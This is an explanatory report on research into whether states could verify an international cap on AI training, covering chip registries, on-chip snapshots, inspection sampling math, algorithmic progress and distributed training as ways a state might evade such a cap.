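# Assumptions behind feasibility studies of verifying international limits on AI training

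## What are these studies, and what do they conclude?

Since 2023 a small group of researchers has studied whether states could check each other's compliance with an international limit on training large AI models. In their feasibility studies, they read the literature, talk to experts, sketch a verification scheme and look for ways around it, usually without building any of it. Most conclude that verification could work, but they disagree on whether it could work soon or only after years of engineering. No treaty limiting AI training is in force, so the studies concern a future agreement. They mention the United States and China most often.

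### Why anyone would count chips

Training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. "Compute" means both the computing power a run uses and the chips that supply it.

A model consists of numbers called weights, which training adjusts step by step. A large model has too many weights to fit in the memory of any one chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) explains that the developer therefore splits them across many chips, which calculate each adjustment jointly. This requires hundreds or thousands of specialized data-center chips, connected by very fast links and running for weeks or months. Gaming cards have slower links, so they would be much less efficient for the largest runs.

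Shavit converts the computation used in training into chip time. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. An H100, a data-center chip from Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. Training GPT-3 would therefore take roughly 3,640 H100-days, which is 3,640 H100s running for a day or about ten running for a year. This assumes that every chip works at full capacity, so a real run needs more. Shavit also projected a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for a much larger version of DeepMind's model Chinchilla, which would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. Since AI chips come in many types, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents has the capacity of 10,000 H100s, whichever chips it uses.

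Verifiers focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and therefore hard to track. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, methods for looking inside a finished model can't yet prove much to an outsider. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

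States might want to verify two kinds of limit on AI training. A training cap forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP, while a training ban forbids all further training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is a detailed example of a cap. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict training by FLOP thresholds and track AI chips to verify compliance.

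A government that signs such a treaty may end up worse off than if neither side had signed if it holds back while its rival secretly carries on, and it cannot tell from outside whether the rival is complying. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Arms control treaties have overcome this kind of distrust before. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was observing the same limits.

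Diplomacy on AI has not come that far. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two governments would open talks by November. In late September, the two presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither side has explained how that will work.

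### The vocabulary of checking

The literature borrows the terms Prover and Verifier from computer security. The Prover must show that it is complying, and the Verifier checks. In a treaty between two powers, each plays both roles. The Prover first reports its chips and data centers. Those it reports are called declared compute, and any it leaves out are undeclared compute.

Shavit assumes that the Prover is a covert adversary, a term from cryptography for a party that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Such a Prover lets inspectors in and answers their questions while looking for a way to cheat undetected.

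A Verifier can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The detection probability is the chance that it discovers a given violation within a stated time. A false alarm is a signal of violation set off by a permitted activity. For example, a climate simulation could be mistaken for a training run, because both may draw a lot of power for a long time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware-based checks, notes that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training by its power use.

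An on-chip mechanism is a checking function that the manufacturer builds into the AI chip or its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. It might, for example, log the chip's activity. An off-chip mechanism, such as a power meter or a tap on a network cable, monitors from outside the chip. In re-execution, the Verifier reruns part of a declared workload on trusted chips and checks whether it gets the reported result. Most schemes also rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence officers.

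### Six studies

The earliest of the six main studies, by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University, works out a single scheme in some technical detail. Firmware on each chip saves a fingerprint of the model's weights at random moments. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, and the Verifier re-executes parts of it to check whether they lead to the saved fingerprints. Governments track chips from the factory onward so that inspectors know what to sample, and the inspectors use a formula to decide how many chips to examine. Shavit concludes that if the Prover cooperates, the Verifier will detect a violation "with high probability". Refusing to cooperate would count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit. But Shavit presents the scheme as "a high-level solution design" that depends on solving a set of open problems. One is how to tell a true training record from a forged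 one, and other researchers had already fooled the existing methods. If these problems can't be solved, Shavit writes, the design will have to change or offer weaker guarantees.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, collected ten methods instead of designing one system. A state can use five of them without anyone's permission, including satellite images, customs records and tips from whistleblowers. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which need the suspected country's consent. The last two depend on special features in the chips. The authors reviewed work on AI and arms control and interviewed experts informally, and they do not present the result as systematic. They also list ways to evade the methods, such as putting a data center underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water. They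 claim that the ten methods "could detect" unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, but add that "No single method is foolproof" and hope that the strengths of one will cover the weaknesses of another.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, said more about when each tool might be ready. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI built under present conditions would probably kill everyone, though they present the views as their own. They reviewed the literature, talked to experts, and gave rough estimates of feasibility and development time. Their main conclusion is that verifying many AI agreements is "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon", but they also write that the vast majority of the approaches are "not ready to be implemented, requiring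 years of R&D first".

The two statements are compatible, because Scher and Thiergart expect physical access to substitute for missing technology. If a government lets foreign inspectors into its data centers to count chips and install cameras, much of the verification can begin at once. Feasibility "very soon" therefore depends on a degree of openness that no government has yet offered for its AI chips. Feasibility also depends on what an agreement aims to verify. For the goal closest to a training cap, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large run, they write that verification "appears difficult". MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language restatement from March 2026, also concludes that "it seems possible to set up a verification regime", but lists no fewer obstacles. It adds that the market for chips specialized for running finished models has been growing since 2024, and that a determined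 state might be able to use these chips for training anyway.

Two larger studies appeared in July 2025. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), working mainly from the research organization RAND, combined a literature review with 18 interviews in which they asked experts to point out errors and omissions. They describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews of staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance alone once fully built. They conclude that "states could eventually verify compliance", but they also write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested", and that a cheater could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. The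 layers that rely on people could start sooner.

The other July study, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, has 27 authors, who do not each endorse every claim in it. It draws on the literature and on informal exchanges between specialists in cryptography, machine learning and international relations. It distinguishes agreements that are verifiable in theory, meaning that a breach would leave evidence a Verifier could discover, from those that are verifiable in practice, and focuses on the practical question. It makes four deliberately pessimistic assumptions so that its proposals will still work if conditions turn out to be unfavorable.

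Harack and colleagues mainly conclude that verification of many AI agreements "appears possible even without speculative advances in verification technology". The agreements they consider verifiable today are things like pooling resources for a common project or, within political limits, sharing chips. For rules on what data centers may compute, which would include a training limit, their summary table has "No" for today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort. In the text, they write that verifying such rules is possible "within a few years if serious efforts are made". They add that without political will, AI computations will stay largely unverifiable.

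In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory argue that earlier authors listed measures without asking where each one stops working. They sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals, including the draft treaty and the four studies by Wasil, Scher, Baker, Harack and their co-authors. Four of the eight specify a cap on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. They then estimated how well each kind of measure works as the facilities that a violator needs get smaller. They still call control of hardware "a promising way to enforce international AI agreements", but they judge that finding hidden capacity "determines whether verification succeeds", and that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out" if a state tries to conceal them.

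*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper published on November 24, 2026, examines the narrower question of what the two countries could and could not verify together, in light of past cooperation. The paper has American, Chinese and other authors.

### How far the verdicts agree

The six conclusions, as worded, do not all support the same proposition. Shavit's "high probability" describes a finished system, after someone has solved the open problems. "Could detect", in Wasil and colleagues, describes what a method might do under favorable conditions, and it would still be true of a method that usually failed. Baker and colleagues give no date for "eventually", whereas Harack and colleagues estimate a few years, provided governments make the effort. Koopmanschap and Barten make no overall prediction but identify the part most likely to fail.

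The authors also did not reach their conclusions independently. Miles Brundage co-wrote both July 2025 studies. Scher co-wrote the 2024 study, the draft treaty and the report by Harack and colleagues. Wasil and colleagues thank Baker for suggestions. For chips already under control, Koopmanschap and Barten take much of what they treat as technically sufficient from the draft treaty. This overlap is not improper and is hard to avoid in such a young field, but it makes agreement among the studies weaker evidence than if separate teams had started from scratch.

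Opinion looks less settled among a slightly wider group of experts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board prepared its brief with the help of a roundtable of fifteen experts, including Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager. The board reported no consensus on verification between states through hardware mechanisms. The most optimistic experts expected production at scale after two years and some tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic estimate was "total impossibility". A defender of the studies can fairly answer that this disagreement concerns hardware, and that inspections and whistleblowers do not require new chips. However, the schemes that the studies' authors trust most against a determined state do use hardware of some kind.

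### One problem in three parts

The studies list different tools, but most divide the work of verification in the same way. Baker and colleagues give the clearest version, adapted from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs.

For declared use, the Prover reports what its chips did, and the Verifier has to establish that the report is true and that the activity was allowed. Both checks are needed because a state might describe a legal run that never took place, or honestly report a run that breaks the cap and hope that nobody notices.

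A declared data center could also do work that its owner leaves out of the report, which is unaccounted use. Suppose a state declares a site with 10,000 H100s and truthfully reports 90 percent of their work over 100 days. The unreported 10 percent is 100,000 H100-days, enough at full capacity for about 27 training runs the size of GPT-3. Checking the reported work more carefully would not reveal any of these runs, so the Verifier needs some measure of how much the chips did in total.

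The last case is hidden compute, meaning chips that the state never declared. They may be in a secret building, in a corner of a known data center, or spread across many small sites.

If the declared uses are lawful, the declared chips did nothing else and no other chips exist, then it follows that the state has kept the agreement. A violation needs to evade only one of these checks, so a rational Prover that wants to cheat will choose the weakest. Baker and colleagues note that a state could also commit a small violation under each heading, and that together these could add up to a large one.

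The table shows how the studies propose to handle each part.

| Study | Declared use | Unaccounted use | Hidden compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Re-execution of pieces of the training record | Random logging by chips, with inspections of a sample | Tracking of every new chip from factory to owner |
| Wasil and colleagues | Inspection of code and training records | Activity logs on chips, energy readings | Satellites, customs and financial data, whistleblowers |
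| Scher and Thiergart | Re-execution in a data center that both sides trust | Proof that too few chip-hours remain for a violation | Chip registry, inspections, cameras, supply-chain tracking |
| Baker and colleagues | Chip logs, network taps or re-execution | Sensor readings set against the declared work | Inspection of chips, intelligence, whistleblowers |
| Harack and colleagues | Tests on the Prover's real data in a neutral data center | Inspected hardware that fingerprints all activity | Satellite images and intelligence |
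| Koopmanschap and Barten | Constant monitoring, with shutdown as a last resort | The same monitoring | Tracking of new chips, a search for old ones |

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem differently. They combine declared and unaccounted use into one task, preventing "escape" from monitored facilities, and split hidden compute into two, according to whether the chips are new or already exist. They make this split because a treaty can control new chips at a few factories, while someone has to search for existing ones.

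### Five assumptions

Whether a scheme of this kind would work depends mainly on five assumptions. One is the size of the violation it must detect. Baker and colleagues aimed to detect the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and a method that can do that may not detect the use of a few hundred. Another is what probability of detection counts as good enough, and how many false alarms governments would tolerate to achieve it.

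The studies also have to assume how much money, skill and patience the other side will put into hiding violations. The date when verification tools become available matters because an agreement signed next year could use only the tools that exist by then, which favors inspectors and cameras over new chips.

The fifth assumption is that the Verifier's inventory of chips is complete. The inventory would have to include the AI chips that companies made and sold before the agreement took effect. Shavit wrote in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of these chips were already in circulation, that many lacked the security features the scheme needs, and that governments might not be able to find them all. A year later, Scher and Thiergart estimated that there were millions of relevant chips and said they knew of no central record of where they were.

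## How large a violation must the checks be able to catch?

Studies that conclude verification is feasible show this only for violations above some size, which they usually assume before assessing any tools.

### From operations to chips

The four training caps that Koopmanschap and Barten compared come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. All but Al Ramiah and colleagues also set a lower limit, and runs between that limit and the cap are legal but need a license or monitoring.

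Inspectors look for chips rather than operations, so the table below converts each cap into chips and days. It assumes that an H100 runs at 40 percent of its peak speed during training, which gives about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day.

| Proposal | Forbidden above (FLOP) | License or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100-days to reach the cap | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 29,000 | 290 |
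| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none stated | 290,000 | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 29 million | 290,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 29 million | 290,000 |

The highest caps (10²⁷ FLOP) are a thousand times the lowest (10²⁴ FLOP), so the inspectors' job depends heavily on which cap applies. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At 40 percent utilization, the whole site would need 19 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only 28 minutes to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors at such a site would therefore be looking for weeks of unexplained work under the higher cap, but as little as half an hour of it under the lower one.

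Baker and colleagues aim to detect "large-scale" activity, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for months under one entity's control, even if the chips are in many places. They don't set a FLOP number, but 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 9,000 running for six months about 6 × 10²⁵. A system that meets this standard should catch a breach of a 10²⁷ cap, but it could miss a run that uses several times the compute the draft treaty allows.

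Baker and colleagues chose this scale because a much higher threshold might fail to cover future models that are close to the frontier and dangerous, while a much lower one would mean intruding on small clusters and even consumer hardware. Small violations are also harder to measure, because many verification methods rely on samples and approximations, and a small discrepancy may look like statistical noise. They avoided tying the definition to a particular chip, since today's industrial hardware may later be consumer hardware. The violation they aim to catch therefore grows as chips get faster, which makes the checks more likely to miss the training of a dangerous model, especially if the compute needed for one shrinks in the meantime.

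Shavit uses a FLOP threshold, but the scheme guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice that size. A fingerprint of the weights from the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the legal limit. The Verifier can compensate by designing its checks around half the legal limit, but this requires more inspections, because the number of chips to inspect rises roughly in inverse proportion to the threshold. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would require more than 2,000 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

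### The point where enforcement breaks down

A low threshold creates some problems that extra inspectors can't solve. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a measure stops working, and they argue that different parts of verification stop working at different thresholds. Monitoring chips in known facilities gets more expensive as the threshold falls, but it remains possible because inspectors can check each chip. Tracking new chips also remains fairly effective. A very low threshold might make small secret chip factories worthwhile, but these would still be easier to find than the data centers that matter at the same threshold.

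The search for hidden data centers is the first check to fail as violations get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it becomes unreliable below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for a site that nobody is trying to conceal. A site of that size could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷, so a state that wanted to break the highest caps in a reasonable time would need a larger site, which would be easier to detect. A state could break a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ at a single site that is too small to find reliably.

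### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Governments care about what a model can do, and a cap on FLOP is a substitute for limiting that directly. Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same capability, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. A high cap that never changed would therefore allow more capable models over time. Using an older estimate of threefold progress a year, Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have required only about 1,000 in 2024.

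Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, describes two consequences of dangerous models taking less compute to train. Governments have to lower the cap on monitored clusters, because a legal training run can now produce a dangerous model. Small clusters that nobody monitors also become large enough to train one. Barnett adds that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if progress continued until, for instance, a single consumer graphics card was enough.

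The rate of algorithmic progress is not well known. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks onto a single scale of capability. From three generations of Meta's Llama models, they estimated how much capability extra compute buys when the training recipe stays the same. They credited the rest of the improvement among leading models to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, but the range runs from no fall to a factor of fifty. Much of this uncertainty arises because the two older Llama generations imply a factor of four or five, while Llama 3.1 implies twenty.

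Other recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least training compute. Its headline figure of sixtyfold a year depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

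An agreement might also slow progress. The draft treaty restricts research as well as training, and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes after corresponding with the treaty's drafters that software would still improve by 50 percent a year. The next table shows how each rate of improvement would affect a cap meant to block a fixed level of capability over three years. The chip numbers again assume a 100-day run at 40 percent utilization.

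| Yearly fall in compute needed | A cap of 10²⁷ must become | H100s for that run | A cap of 10²⁵ must become | H100s for that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (research restricted) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 86,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 860 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 110 |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 4.6 × 10²² | 13 |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 290 | 10²² | 3 |
| 60× | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 1 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | less than 1 |

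If the compute needed falls threefold a year, even the highest cap, which starts at 10²⁷, drops to the breaking point, the level of a 10,000-chip site, in about three years. At sixfold it takes less than two years, and at tenfold about a year and a half. At the restricted rate it takes more than eight years. How long a training cap remains verifiable may therefore depend on whether states can also restrict research. Barnett expects that states would need such restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months, but concedes that verifying them may be hard.

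Faster chips add to the problem. The table uses H100-equivalents, which already account for differences in chip speed, but a violator also cares about money and space. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, or a factor of 3.3 over three years. Combined with sixfold annual algorithmic progress, that would cut the hardware cost of a given capability to about one seven-hundredth over the same period.

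There is good reason to doubt that progress under a cap would follow past trends. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a decade of innovations made very small training runs only about eight times more efficient, whereas an earlier estimate for the field as a whole was 22,000 times. It argues that the most important innovations, above all the Transformer design behind today's language models, save a larger share of the compute in larger runs. If so, part of the measured progress came from building bigger models, and a cap that stopped this growth would also slow progress. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but not conclusive, because the paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸.

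Other evidence is less reassuring. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds the largest efficiency gains below the frontier, where the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers. Past research also had little reason to concentrate on small runs, since companies could keep buying chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting limit on compute might lead developers to look for algorithms that use it more efficiently. A violator could also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. A cap on new training would not remove existing large models, which could serve as teachers.

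### Training without one large site

The figures so far are for a violator that puts all its chips in one place. Developers have done this because chips normally exchange updates after every training step, which requires very fast connections. A family of methods called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication") relaxes this requirement by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes.

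This already works at moderate scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, presents a version that tolerates hardware failures. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four regions of the United States matched the quality of training in a single data center, using 236 times less bandwidth than the standard distributed method. Rahman reports that the largest published DiLoCo-type run, which trained Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half the draft treaty's cap and one two-thousandth of the highest caps.

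Rahman built a simulator to estimate how far distributed training could go if a violator kept every site below the draft treaty's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents and used ordinary internet connections for up to two years. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and about $31 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. For 10²⁶ FLOP it would cost $3.8 billion, because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. The small sites also lack the memory for a model of the ideal size, so a distributed run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model no better than one a normal data center could train with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

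These results rely on a long extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of the model and 16 billion parameters, then applied them to up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the conclusion that distributed training can exceed the proposed caps robust, but not the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP. Low caps require little extrapolation, and Covenant-72B is nearly enough evidence on its own that distributed training can exceed them.

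Who might do this also matters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that decentralized training was growing about twentyfold a year and was technically feasible at frontier scale, but that decentralized developers were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. This is somewhat reassuring about volunteer networks, but less so about a government, which could connect a few dozen medium-sized sites with good cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run of this kind for ordinary commercial purposes, using about a dozen very large sites spread over thousands of kilometers.

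### What each assumption does to the verdict

Shavit's scheme assumes that the most advanced, and therefore most dangerous, models will continue to need large-scale training. Shavit acknowledges "intense disagreement" about this in the field. If the assumption holds, the Verifier can concentrate on a small number of enormous runs and needs few inspections to catch them. Some evidence supports it. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the "Secret Sauce" paper attributes advances at the frontier mainly to compute.

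But the premise suits some agreements better than others. If states want to supervise the largest runs of the day, the threshold can rise with the frontier, by a factor of 125 over three years at the current rate, and the runs remain conspicuous. A training cap, however, is meant to stop models from reaching a certain capability at all. Under a cap, legal runs stop growing, while the compute needed to reach that capability keeps falling. Shavit suggests that verifiers could compensate by gradually adjusting enforcement to smaller quantities of chips, but older chips that nobody can locate limit how small a violation they can detect.

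Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions, including that training spread across many data centers will lose little efficiency and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They conclude that verification must cover small data centers as well as large ones. Their verdict is more robust than Shavit's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on dangerous training staying large-scale. But it also makes verification a much larger task, because more sites need inspection and monitoring equipment. They add that an agreement might have to cover the most powerful consumer graphics cards or limit what those cards can do.

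Under this assumption, some of Harack and colleagues' own methods also become less effective. They rely on satellite images and intelligence to catch undeclared sites, and small sites are harder to detect with either. Their pessimism therefore sets a demanding test for the equipment inside declared data centers, but it doesn't show that a Verifier could find undeclared ones. Milton Mueller, a critic whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites, goes further and argues that governing AI compute as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

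### Could inspectors still catch a distributed run?

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) accepts that distributed training left a loophole in the draft treaty but argues that states can close it. It proposes requiring registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its computing speed is below the limit. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and force the violator to use five times as many sites. Such a network would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians to visit them, any of whom might reveal the operation. Inspectors who found one site might be able to trace the others. Most chips would already be in monitored facilities, leaving few to divert.

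Distributing a training run wastes compute, so the violator needs more chips in total, and a good chip registry makes those harder to obtain. Splitting a run also doesn't hide chips that are already on the register, since the inspectors in Shavit's proposal would sample them wherever they were. Rahman ranks chip tracking, whistleblower programs and conventional intelligence among the most effective countermeasures, and expects bandwidth limits and internet traffic monitoring to be largely ineffective.

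The argument is strongest for the largest runs. Tens of thousands of sites are hard to keep secret, but a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP needs so little hardware that only a few people would have to know about it. Such a run costs a few million dollars, and doubling that would not deter a government. Unless the restrictions on research held, algorithmic progress would also gradually shrink dangerous runs toward this smaller size. The claim that few chips would be left to divert also assumes that states had found nearly all of them when the agreement began. MIRI concludes that a violator would be "highly unlikely" to keep such an operation secret, but gives no probability.

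## How likely must detection be, and where do the targets come from?

Once a Verifier knows how large a violation it must catch, it still has to decide what chance of missing one it will accept. Shavit's target is a 90 percent chance that inspectors catch an illegal training run within 30 days of its end. Others describe the goal in words. Koopmanschap and Barten ask for "high confidence" that monitored sites commit no violations, and Baker and colleagues want states to be able to verify compliance "confidently". Harack and colleagues leave the level of certainty to negotiators.

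Conclusions about feasibility are hard to compare unless studies give a number for how likely detection must be. A system that catches one violation in three and a system that catches 99 in 100 can both detect violations, but under Shavit's scheme the second needs about eleven times as many inspections.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors in Shavit's scheme examine a random sample of chips, looking for the fingerprints, or snapshots, that the firmware has saved. A single snapshot from the illegal part of a run is enough to expose it, so the inspectors only need to draw one incriminating chip. The number of chips they must inspect in each monitoring period, s, is

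s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

Here q is the chance that one random inspection finds an incriminating snapshot:

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Target detection probability | 0.9 |
| Tₘ | Days between rounds of inspection | 30 |
| T | Days the illegal run lasts | 365 |
| H | Threshold, in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | FLOP one chip performs per day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (an H100 at full speed) |
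| C | Chips the Prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The example comes from a row in Shavit's table for a projected 280-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. Dividing H by a gives about 114,600 H100-days of work, which would keep 314 chips busy for a year. If the Prover owns 100,000 chips, a randomly inspected chip has a 0.314 percent chance of being one of them.

That chip must also hold a snapshot. It saves 0.1 snapshots a day at random times, or three in 30 days on average, so there is a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) that it saves none in that period. Multiplying 0.314 percent by 95 percent, the chance that it saves at least one, gives q, about 0.298 percent.

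The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. It falls to 10 percent when n reaches 771, so the inspectors need to examine 771 chips over the year, or about 63 a month. The same calculation gives 7 inspections a year for a Prover with 1,000 chips and about 77,200 for one with ten million. All three results match Shavit's row. (The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but the printed numbers come out exactly only if the run lasts a year and the inspectors return every 30 days.)

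On average, 771 inspections would find 2.3 incriminating chips. Whenever such chips are a small share of the total, a 90 percent detection target requires a random sample that contains about 2.3 of them on average, because a sample with that average has a one in ten chance of containing none.

A Prover might try to evade detection by using fewer chips for longer. Halving the number of chips halves the chance that any one inspection finds the run, but the run then lasts through twice as many rounds of inspection. Shavit calculated that even a run 100 times as long would reduce the detection probability by less than 5 percent. Using more chips for less time helps the inspectors, because the run produces the same total number of snapshots but spreads them over more chips.

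### Twenty million chips

The largest stock in Shavit's table is ten million chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count by Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The next table applies the formula to 20 million chips, treating each as one H100 and keeping the same snapshot rate, 30-day rounds and year-long run. It also uses Shavit's estimate that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four each working day.

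| Threshold (FLOP) | H100s needed for a year-long run | Inspections a year for 90% | Inspectors for 90% | Inspections a year for 99% | Inspectors for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 1,530,000 | 1,530 | 3,060,000 | 3,060 |
| 10²⁵ | 317 | 153,000 | 153 | 306,000 | 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 3,170 | 15,300 | 15 | 30,600 | 31 |
| 10²⁷ | 31,700 | 1,530 | 2 | 3,050 | 3 |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would be looking for one chip in about 63,000 and would need a staff of 153. Shavit's estimate of 232 was higher because it assumed a stock with 1.5 times as much computing power, which can hide more runs. The draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require a staff more than five times the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency's.

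Raising the target from 90 to 99 percent doubles the work, because the inspectors then need 4.6 expected finds instead of 2.3. Each further tenfold reduction in the chance of a miss adds another 2.3. So if the formula's conditions hold, very high detection probabilities require fairly little extra work, and lowering the threshold by a factor of ten takes far more work than lowering the chance of a miss by the same factor.

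The totals could be too high or too low. Shavit assumes that the illegal run uses every chip at full speed. At a more realistic 40 percent, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would occupy two and a half times as many chips, and inspectors could find it with about 61,000 inspections a year. But many of the 20 million chips may be faster than an H100. If the average chip were twice as fast, the number of inspections needed would double.

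The staff numbers also leave out the work that follows an inspection. Each inspected chip would hold about three snapshots from the previous month, so 153,000 inspections a year would yield roughly 460,000 snapshots. The Prover has to supply a training record for each one, even if it came from a small legal run, because inspectors can't tell from a snapshot alone how large the run was. The two sides then have to check these records on computers they both trust.

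### What the formula takes for granted

The 90 percent is a conditional probability. It applies only if several other parts of the scheme work perfectly.

The Verifier needs a complete register of chips, since inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about. If the compute threshold is low, the register would have to be extremely accurate. A register that listed 99.99 percent of 20 million chips would omit 2,000, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 145 days at 40 percent of full speed. Chips sold before the agreement make such accuracy difficult.

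The Verifier must also sample chips at random, in a way the Prover can't predict or influence. In Shavit's scheme, the Verifier requests chips by serial number and checks that the Prover produces the right ones. If a Prover reports that many of its chips are lost or destroyed, the Verifier can investigate. Several companies, perhaps on their government's orders, could each contribute a few chips to a shared run. To guard against this, an international Verifier would have to sample all owners' chips as a single pool, which is why the calculation above uses the worldwide stock.

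The snapshot firmware has to work on every chip that takes part in the run. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. The formula assumes they always will. If they missed half of the tampered chips at random, the Verifier could compensate by doubling the number of inspections. But extra inspections would not catch a method of tampering that left no visible trace on any chip, or a forged training record that passed every test.

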